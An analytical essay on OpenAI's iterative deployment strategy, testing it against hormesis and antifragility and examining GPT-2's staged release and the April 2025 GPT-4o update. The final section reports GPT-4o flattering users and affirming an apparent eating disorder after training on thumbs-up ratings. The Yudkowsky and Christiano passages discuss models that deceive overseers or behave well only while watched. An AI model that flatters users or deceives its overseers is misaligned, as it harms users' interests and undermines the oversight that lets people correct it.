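# Iterative Deployment and the Case for Learning from Small AI Failures

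## The argument for gradual release and its likeness to hormesis

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively more capable AI systems and using what happens after each release to make the next system safer. Its best-known advocates are OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The central text is OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which proposed reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a series of releases. The essay defines AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Gradual release was meant to let developers and everyone else encounter AI's failures while they were still small.

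The idea that people should meet a danger in small amounts first is much older than AI. Toxicologists call one version hormesis, in which a low dose of a stressor benefits an organism and a high dose harms it. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, coined "antifragility" for gaining from shocks and variability, within limits, rather than merely surviving them. Neither word appears in *Planning for AGI and beyond* or in *Our principles*, Altman's restatement of April 2026. The comparison comes from outside OpenAI, whose case does not depend on it. It is still useful because toxicologists have had to specify how large the benefit of a low dose is, over what range of doses it holds, and how often it fails to appear. Neither OpenAI text gives such figures for AI failures.

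### Five premises and an exit clause

OpenAI did not write its argument as a list, but it comes apart fairly cleanly into five premises.

1. **Theory predicts poorly.** Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, and what seems right in theory often turns out more strangely in practice.
2. **Use reveals failures.** Operating systems in the real world, with quick feedback, shows developers what planning in a vacuum would miss.
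3. **Early failures are cheap.** People can work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".
4. **Lessons accumulate.** Experience with one system makes the next one safer. OpenAI's example is its move from the first version of GPT-3, a language model that was hard to steer, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT.
5. **Society adapts alongside.** A gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the systems, adjust the economy and put regulation in place.

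OpenAI concluded that it should keep deploying less powerful versions of the technology to minimise what it called "one shot to get it right" scenarios. In such a scenario, nobody can undo a failure in the first serious test of a powerful system, so there is no second test.

Premises 1 and 2 are the easiest to grant because they require only that real users find things that internal testers miss. Premise 3 is in tension with them, since the wide use that reveals rare failures also increases the harm they do. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a few hundred testers will probably never see it. If a hundred million users have one conversation each, the fault will affect about a hundred of them.

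The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. This premise relies on a continuity assumption, that AI capabilities and risks grow without jumps large enough to make earlier lessons useless. OpenAI's own forecast casts some doubt on this. The company expected that AI able to speed up its own development could change the world surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition with a slow start would probably go fast in its final stages. If so, developers would have the least time to learn between releases when the lessons mattered most. OpenAI recognized this difficulty and wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe and that AGI developers might have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

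OpenAI also wrote in the essay that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans. It named three downsides that might tip the balance: empowering malicious actors, causing social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. It did not name a measure, a threshold or a person who would decide. Elsewhere in the essay it called for independent audits before release and for public standards on when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, but it did not tie either of them to this commitment. The clearest evidence that failures are no longer small is a large failure, and if OpenAI waits for one before changing its plans, it will act too late to prevent it.

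### Altman's restatements, 2023 to 2026

Altman defended the strategy repeatedly in the spring of 2023. The week OpenAI released GPT-4, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the outside world finds strengths and weaknesses the company could never have found internally, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. Building in public, he said, meant releasing deeply imperfect things: "We want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low." As evidence that the approach worked, he pointed to political bias in the first ChatGPT. He was not proud of that bias, he said, but many critics thought GPT-4 had much reduced it.

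That lesson did carry over from one model to the next, but it was an easy case because the two models were closely related and anyone who typed a question could see the fault. In the same interview Altman said that nobody had yet found a way to align a very powerful system. He vouched for OpenAI's existing method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, only at the current scale. In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Altman answered "Relatively is the key word" when the journalist Kara Swisher asked him why the stakes were not already high (*On With Kara Swisher*, New York magazine, 2023).

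Altman gave his fullest defence of gradual release to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Senator Chris Coons asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to deploy. Altman explained why the company deploys models at all. While systems are still weak, he said, people need to gain experience with them, "to have contact with reality", and to work out what would make them safer. He contrasted this with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it to the world all at once. He added that each model must meet a safety standard before release, and that OpenAI had spent more than six months working on GPT-4 after training it.

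Altman called this the only way he had seen a technology of such magnitude reach a very good outcome. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the US Food and Drug Administration's, and an agency with the power to recall products afterwards. Drug developers also learn from graded exposure, but they begin with a few consenting volunteers, and a regulator decides whether the next step may go ahead. So AI developers have options other than secrecy and public release, and the premise that use reveals failures does not determine who the early users should be.

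The hearing also produced evidence for and against the premise that society adapts. Altman recalled that Photoshop fooled people for a while, until they learned that an image might be doctored. But social media, which several senators had in mind, suggests that institutions may not use the time that gradual arrival gives them. It spread gradually and its harms were in plain view, yet Coons said that Congress had demonstrably failed to regulate it.

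Altman (2025) made the strongest version of the claim in *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, where he wrote that developers have no better method of making AI safe than "iteratively and gradually releasing it into the world". The 2023 essay had called gradual deployment the best way to steward AGI into existence and had listed technical alignment work as a separate task. *Reflections* described release as the best way to make AI safe, with feedback from real applications guiding the research.

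Later texts are more guarded. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) distinguished two futures. In one, AI behaves like earlier technologies and society adjusts in the usual way. In the other, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives at a speed humanity has not seen, and ordinary adaptation may not be enough. For both, OpenAI recommended an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity, whose standards, monitoring and emergency response teams cut the risk of using the internet to a level society could live with. It also wrote that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. This limits learning by release, because past a certain level of capability developers must know how to align and control a system before they deploy it.

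In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) made this part of the doctrine by presenting society-wide resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment, a strategy he traced to OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2. He wrote that he did not mean it as "our only safety strategy", since OpenAI must still make safe systems and do technical alignment work. He also expected periods in which developers would have to solve serious problems together with governments before going further. Extremely capable models, for example, might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and he wanted countermeasures that work against any pathogen. This is far from the original idea of learning from small failures, because nobody proposes causing a small pandemic to learn from it. Resilience in this sense means building defences before the failure, based on a prediction, which premise 1 said people do badly.

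The exit clause is also closer to being used. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 2026, after one of that year's incidents with AI agents, Altman was saying on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden" around new capabilities. In November, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

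### Hormesis

Hormesis researchers measure hardening through exposure. The pharmacologist Hugo Schulz reported the pattern in the late 1880s, when he found that many poisons stimulated the metabolism of yeast at low concentrations. The main modern advocate of hormesis is Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He and his colleagues define it as an adaptive response to a disturbance. A mild stress upsets the organism's internal balance, and the organism redirects resources to restore it. The repair overshoots a little, so the organism does better for a time than an unstressed one, but a large dose overwhelms the repair.

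The benefit is modest, with a peak response typically 30–60% above that of untreated controls, according to *The chemoprotective hormetic effects of rosmarinic acid*. The helpful doses usually span a 10- to 20-fold range just below the toxic dose, though the range often exceeds 50-fold and in a few cases 1,000-fold.

Researchers produce hormesis in several ways. The most suggestive for AI is preconditioning, in which the experimenter gives an organism a small dose before a toxic one, and the organism withstands the toxic dose better. *Hormesis*, a review of work on aloe vera, includes this method. Advocates of gradual release hope for roughly the same effect, but the experimenter knows both doses and chooses the gap between them.

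Researchers dispute how general hormesis is. Calabrese and his colleagues examined about 668 dose-response relationships that met criteria fixed in advance, and estimated the frequency of hormesis at 37%. Mushak argued that the figure should be 11%. Calabrese (2010), in *Hormesis*, replied that Mushak had used the wrong denominator. Even at 37%, most of the relationships had no demonstrated hormetic response. Some of those studies may have missed a real effect, but the 37% figure does not justify assuming that any given stressor strengthens whatever is exposed to it.

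*Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions* objects to the word "adaptive". It points out that researchers usually observe stimulation at low doses and inhibition at high ones, and that calling this adaptation implies the organism comes to no harm, without attention to the underlying mechanism. Stimulation can be harmful, as when it makes a tumour grow faster. An AI failure may likewise stimulate new policies, patches and safety teams, but it is easier to observe this activity than to tell whether it protects anyone.

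Two differences weaken the comparison with hormesis. An organism repairs itself through mechanisms that evolution has tested, but after an AI failure people have to decide to make the repair, often while competing to ship the next product. Also, in the simplest preconditioning experiments the second exposure is a larger dose of the same stressor, whereas a new AI model may fail in ways its predecessor never did.

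### Antifragility and its limits

Taleb's idea of antifragility is broader than hormesis. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, quote his contrast with resilience: "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better."

In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb stressed that the thing that benefits from a failure is often not the thing that failed. Individual restaurants often go bankrupt, and the restaurant trade improves as a result. Each plane crash kills the people on board but makes later flights safer, because investigators find the cause and airlines change their practice. A bank failure, by contrast, makes the next one more likely. A system can gain from the failure of its parts when they fail separately and someone passes on the lesson.

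Describing this process as "learning" tends to obscure who benefits and who is harmed. When a released model harms a user, the gains go to later users and the developer. Airline passengers at least benefit from a system that investigates accidents and publishes the findings to every airline.

Taleb's other limit is ruin, meaning an irrecoverable loss. Only something that survives shocks can gain from them. Suppose each release carried a 1% chance of irrecoverable disaster. The chance of getting through a hundred releases would be 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%, and in the other 63% of cases the lessons from earlier releases would be useless. Where ruin is possible, the average benefit of small failures is therefore the wrong measure. OpenAI's wish to avoid "one shot" scenarios is a wish to avoid situations where ruin is possible.

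Jin and Lee ask AI safety researchers to adopt antifragility as a goal. Their complaint is that the field certifies a system once, against fixed tests, and then treats it as safe, although its surroundings change, its designers have blind spots, and a system that never meets new challenges can lose the ability to handle them. They compare the best possible policy with the policy a community actually chooses on its imperfect picture of the world:

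Δ(t) = V(best policy) − V(policy chosen at time t)

Here V is the value of a policy in the real environment, and Δ(t) is the value lost by acting on a mistaken picture of that environment. To simplify somewhat, they call a system antifragile if the average of Δ over time falls as the community updates its picture, and fragile if that average rises.

The definition is helpful because it makes "getting stronger" measurable in principle. The argument around it is weaker. Jin and Lee say that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems, but the theorem they rely on shows only that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken picture that leads to disaster. It does not show that a given community holds such a picture. Ruin is a problem for their measure too, since an average can fall for years before a single event that nobody recovers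 from. They concede that steady improvement may be unachievable when adversaries adapt quickly, and leave the design of antifragile methods as an open problem.

Their proposal is also more cautious than iterative deployment. They want recoverable failures, produced on purpose in simulations or small trials and within safety limits. Where a test can only happen in live use, they ask for users' consent and a fallback. An advocate of public release can use their terms, but would still have to show that ordinary use by ordinary users is a suitable setting for such tests.

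### Spreading a shock and growing stronger

Arguments for small failures often treat two claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The first is that many small shocks do less harm than one large shock of the same total size. The second is that small failures leave the system stronger.

Simple arithmetic shows how spreading out a shock can reduce harm. Suppose harm equals the square of the shock's size. One shock of size 10 then causes 100 units of harm, while ten shocks of size 1 cause 10 in total. The steps need not be equal, since shocks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 also add up to 10 and cause 30 units of harm. The example shows only that a society with such a harm curve is fragile to large shocks. It doesn't show that society learns from small ones, because the tenth shock of size 1 causes as much harm as the first. It also assumes that people recover between shocks, because ten small shocks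 whose damage builds up unrepaired are equivalent to one shock of size 10. If harm were proportional to the shock's size, spreading it out would not reduce the total.

OpenAI's statement that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one doesn't depend on the hormetic claim that small failures leave developers and society better able to withstand the next ones, but the premise that lessons accumulate does. Even if the hormetic claim is true, it may not be enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose tolerance, the largest failure that developers and society can absorb without lasting damage, starts at 10 and grows by 20% with each release as people learn. The typical failure starts at 4 and grows by 50% with each release, because the systems become more capable and reach more people. After five such increases, the typical failure is about 30, which exceeds the tolerance of about 25.

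| Release | Tolerance | Failure size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 20.3 |
| 6 | 24.9 | 30.4 |

Each of the first five releases causes a failure that stays within society's tolerance, which more than doubles by the fifth. Anyone reviewing the record at that point would see that society had recovered every time and become visibly better at coping, but the sixth failure is too large for it to withstand.

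In the long run, the outcome depends on the two growth rates. Doubling the initial tolerance to 20 only postpones the break to the ninth release. If tolerance also grew by 50%, the break would never come. If the gains from learning had a ceiling like the one toxicologists report, so that tolerance could never rise more than 60% above its starting point, the break would come at the fifth release. There is no particular reason to expect a limit found in yeast and plants to apply to institutions, or to assume that their learning compounds forever.

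The numbers are made up, but at least one pressure on failure size is real. In *Reflections*, Altman reported that ChatGPT had grown from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million, so a fault affecting a fixed share of users would reach three times as many people even if the model had not changed. OpenAI has recognised that it matters how the two rates compare. The 2023 essay called for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase, and Altman told Fridman that he wanted alignment to improve faster than capability. Neither source gives a way to measure the ratio, and without one, nobody can tell from the first five rows of the table whether a sixth like this one will follow.

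For a small AI failure to leave anyone stronger, then, four conditions have to hold.

1. **The failure is contained.** Its harm is limited, and people can reverse it. A failure that ruins something teaches only the survivors, if there are any.
2. **Someone notices it.** Noticing is strictly a part of containment, since harm that nobody sees goes on growing, but it can fail on its own: a fault that users enjoy, or that looks like normal operation, may produce no complaint.
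3. **Developers repair it before the next exposure.** Otherwise the small shocks add up, and the saving from spreading them out disappears.
4. **The repair carries over.** Carry-over is the degree to which a lesson from one system's failure still protects when the next system is more capable. A patch that works only on the model that failed restores that model to where it should have been, and leaves its successor no safer.

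## GPT-2's staged release and whether its lessons carry over

OpenAI first tried gradual release four years before *Planning for AGI and beyond*. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. But it was unreliable, with about half its attempts on familiar topics being reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

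In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it feared people could use GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abusive or fake social media posts, spam, and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Fear of misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive for withholding GPT-2. Toby Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff for his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, and a senior employee told him that withholding the model was "also a symbolic thing". The employee said that progress was rapid and that researchers would not be ready when it mattered unless they started changing their publication habits while doing so still looked like a joke. Staff had also noticed Google researchers mentioning long,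 realistic generated articles as an exciting application, and they wanted to frame the discussion before someone else did.

### Four models in nine months

OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It released them one at a time, roughly three months apart.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
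| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Final report and a stronger detector |

The last release came on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). Between releases OpenAI watched for misuse and gave four research organisations early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied how readers responded to the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detection.

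In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill. The lowest tier was curious or ideologically motivated people with few resources, the middle was programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and the highest was well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. The team monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

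That is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about state-backed groups, which don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and they also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

With the final release, OpenAI reported that the Middlebury researchers had trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and got models that could write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. This showed that the model could do harm, but OpenAI looked for people who had used it that way and found none, which makes GPT-2 an odd test of learning from small failures.

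### How convincing the text was

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. The methodological appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes one stage, run in July 2019 on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. The researchers gave 125 people a real New York Times story about North Korea. They also tested three versions that GPT-2 had written from the story's opening, with 125 people for each version.

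In their first study, a person picked out the most readable outputs. Readers found the picks from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models, the rate was around 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real Times articles. OpenAI had published a comparison in August that showed a wider gap, with 72% of one group finding the GPT-2 articles credible and 83% the real ones.

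Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor, which is closer to how a mass disinformation campaign would work, and measured credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the model OpenAI had released in August, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. This reasoning is reasonable for a single comparison, but a developer who always measures new risk against a model it has already released can approve a long series of small increases without ever judging their total.

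### What the detectors show about carry-over

OpenAI's best detector was RoBERTa, a separate language model it trained to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. It was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model. OpenAI considered this too low for a detector used on its own. In August, it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

Because most text is written by humans, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the text it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them synthetic, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both human and synthetic posts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts are human. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be.

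The same experiments come close to measuring carry-over. Solaiman and colleagues trained detectors on the output of one model size and tested them on the others. With one common way of sampling words, a detector trained on the smallest model's text was about 99% accurate on that model, 97% on the 355-million-parameter model, 91% on the 774-million-parameter model and 79% on the full model. Guessing would score 50%. A detector trained on the full model's text scored 96% or 97% on all four.

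A detector trained on samples from the strongest model therefore also worked on the weaker ones, but one trained on the weakest model became less effective with each step up in size. This happened even though the models shared a design and training data, and the largest was only about twelve times the size of the smallest. It matters because a developer releasing ever stronger models needs protection learned from weaker models to work on stronger ones. OpenAI could retrain the detector on each new model, so its method carried over even where the finished detector did not. But retraining requires samples from the new model, and someone has to do it before that model causes harm.

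### Other laboratories and the limits of delay

Staged release works only if other groups do not publish an equivalent model first. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish his version, but a pair at Brown University published theirs. One of the Brown pair, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for the delay to help much, but saw value in the precedent.

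Each step was also irreversible, because OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, the file that contains the trained model, and could not recall copies that people had downloaded. If the August model had proved dangerous, OpenAI could have withheld the November one but done little else. A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022, Stability AI began by offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

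### The abuse OpenAI expected and the abuse it found

OpenAI handled GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, differently. From June 2020, customers used it through an interface to OpenAI's own computers, so the company could see what they did and cut off their access. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares two years of this experience with OpenAI's forecasts.

OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which someone floods public debate with misleading political text, and for malware written with its coding model, Codex. It later detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

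OpenAI also capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because people running influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. This is good evidence for the 2023 essay's premise that using a model reveals problems that planning misses. OpenAI applied some of the lessons to later models too. It had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data only lightly, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project, and it put more work into filtering for later ones.

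The count of abusers is biased, though, because OpenAI could count only the kinds of abuse it had learned to detect. It built its detection around the abuses it expected and widened it as others came to light. In the same review, it asked which incidents it might still be missing.

### Outsized caution or early iteration

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, reinterpreted the release six years later by contrasting two views of how AGI will arrive. If AGI comes as a sudden leap, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 this way. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

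Miles Brundage, a co-author of the GPT-2 report and later OpenAI's head of policy research, had left the company by then and objected publicly. Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and reports his view that it foreshadowed the approach, since OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution rested on expecting a sudden leap. His larger worry was that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, people who raise concerns about later models will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acts.

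The record supports parts of both accounts. Staff did treat GPT-2 as a rehearsal for more dangerous systems, which fits OpenAI's version. But the employee Shevlane interviewed said the reason for rehearsing was rapid progress, which need not involve a leap. The other account's "100% consistent" is too strong, because in February OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" first appeared in OpenAI's May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance.

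Staged release also differs from iterative deployment in a way that neither side mentions. The larger GPT-2 models existed before the smallest one came out, so lessons from the small model could affect whether and when OpenAI released the larger ones, but not how it built them. Under iterative deployment, experience with one system is also supposed to improve the design of the next. GPT-3 and its successors are a better test of that claim than GPT-2.

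In April 2026 Altman took a position between the two. He wrote that the nervousness about GPT-2 was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced, but that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he called one of the most important things the company had figured out. In the same essay he advised erring on the side of caution under uncertainty and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, which fairly describes what OpenAI did in 2019. The absence of apparent harm does not show that the precaution was a mistake, because OpenAI had to decide while the risk was still uncertain.

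The worry may also have been early rather than wrong. OpenAI listed spam among its fears in 2019 and later found it among the abuses of GPT-3. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the release, later reflected, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that it is hard to forecast when imagined risks will arrive, at what scale and how severely. He concluded that this uncertainty makes such risks a poor basis for policy in the present. That is a difficulty for advocates of precaution, and equally for anyone who waits to act until a risk arrives, because they have to recognise when it has.

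### The continuity assumption

In its 2025 account, OpenAI stated the continuity assumption that the 2023 essay had left implicit. Its evidence was that AI models had steadily become more useful over the years. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was not convinced. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from earlier ones.

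Even steady improvement can produce sudden changes in what a system can do. If a harmful task has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. Someone tracking performance on single steps would see only a modest gain, even though the second model usually completes a task that the first usually fails.

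The doubt is stronger if progress accelerates itself, as the 2023 essay forecast, because a jump would then not depend on how often a company releases products. Earlier releases would have taught people about the weak systems without slowing the arrival of the strong one. OpenAI partly answers this by cautioning that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may test the model in controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. These are sensible precautions against a jump, but in proposing them OpenAI concedes the objection, because each replaces learning from public use with something narrower.

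### Failures that cannot teach

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a more general argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argued that if this works for AI, humanity will probably be all right, so the danger is concentrated in cases where it fails because people can't see the problem or don't survive it.

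This is a good argument about where additional research is most valuable, but a weaker one against gradual release, since developers can also mishandle problems that are visible and fixable. OpenAI proposes to look for hidden failures deliberately by testing models in secure environments with restricted capabilities, including for behaviour nobody has seen in the world. That helps to the extent that the tests resemble real use, and some of the agent failures of 2026 had not shown up in tests. OpenAI's proposal also supports investing in better experiments, which a developer can run without a public release.

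Iterative deployment is hardest to defend when a failure could be unsurvivable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must align the first dangerously capable system on the first critical try, the kind of "one shot" scenario that OpenAI hoped gradual release would minimise. A weak system with bad aims may have no opportunity to take control, or may behave well because it would otherwise be caught. Its good record is then little evidence of what a successor would do once it could succeed. Smaller steps between systems would not solve this problem alone, because a system's incentives change once it is able to take control.

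Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky the same year. He agreed that there is a critical try that developers have to get right, but argued that they can still learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it. For instance, researchers can study whether weaker models deceive their overseers when given a reason to, and which training methods make this more or less likely.

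Christiano's distinction seems right, and it supports a modest version of OpenAI's case. Earlier failures can improve the odds on the critical try but cannot replace it. How much they help depends on whether the weak system fails for the same reasons the strong one would. The GPT-2 detectors give some reason for caution, because they lost accuracy when applied across models, even though those models had no aims and were not trying to evade them.

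### Whether releases use up the time for learning

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), raised a separate objection, which holds even if every lesson carries over. He argued that impressive releases attract money and competitors, so dangerous AI arrives sooner and alignment researchers have less time to prepare, which he called "burning timeline." On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which would cut that time from twenty years to eight. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but the shift toward earlier dates still worried him.

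OpenAI replied that people adjust better, and alignment researchers work better, when they have real systems to work with. Alexander answered that this would justify releasing a system, waiting until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then releasing another. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was about to announce GPT-4. The GPT-2 releases were also only three months apart, but they were stages in the release of a single system, with a review at each stage.

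Alexander then guessed at stronger reasons OpenAI might have:

- **The lead.** A careful company that stays ahead can slow down later, when the systems are dangerous and research on them is most valuable.
- **Computing power.** If developers find the efficient methods now, further progress will depend on building larger computers, which is slow and conspicuous. If they leave those methods undiscovered, a future AI might find them and improve itself very quickly.
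- **The fire alarm.** Faster progress now might bring the first frightening incident years before the worst dangers rather than months before, leaving time for a serious response. Such an incident would be a warning shot, a limited failure that reveals a larger danger in time to act on it.

Alexander doubted all three arguments. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, so the lead had not lasted. Alignment researchers told him they already had enough work with existing models. The plan also required companies to turn cautious just when their products became most lucrative, and governments to respond well to a crisis. Alexander did not specifically rebut the argument from computing power, which is probably the strongest of the three, though it depends on hardware staying scarce for long enough to matter.

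The argument from the lead is in tension with iterative deployment. The argument is that a company should hurry through the early systems because a year spent studying them is worth much less than a year spent studying dangerous ones. Under iterative deployment, a company releases those same early systems to learn from them. A company can hold both views if early lessons carry over to a moderate degree, but relying more heavily on either view weakens its case for the other.

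## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. This case tests iterative deployment better than GPT-2 does, because a very large number of people encountered the fault and OpenAI knew about it when building later models.

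OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller of its two post-mortems. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

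Many of the complaints were about absurd flattery. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Other replies were more worrying. When someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

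### How the update passed its tests

When OpenAI refines a model by reinforcement learning, it scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

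This episode complicates the view that contact with users makes models safer. Thumbs-up ratings from people who liked flattering answers helped teach the model to flatter, and complaints from other users then got the update withdrawn. A rating records whether someone enjoyed one answer, but it contains little information about how a month of such answers affects them.

OpenAI's checks before launch had the same weakness. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The users who got the new version liked it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

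Staff who tried the model by hand noticed a problem. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further, reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to over-the-top validation and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI chose favourable numbers over its testers' judgement, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

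The disagreement between the two accounts matters for the premise that use reveals failures. If the testers had already named the fault, OpenAI learned little about the model from the public release that its own staff could not have told it. Elsewhere, a researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for it in 2022. The release did make the problem urgent, and the outcry sped up OpenAI's existing work on sycophancy tests. That is a real benefit of exposure, but a company can also prioritize such work without an outcry.

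OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process:

- It would treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the checks before release and give more weight to testing by hand.
- It might let volunteers try some updates first, in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

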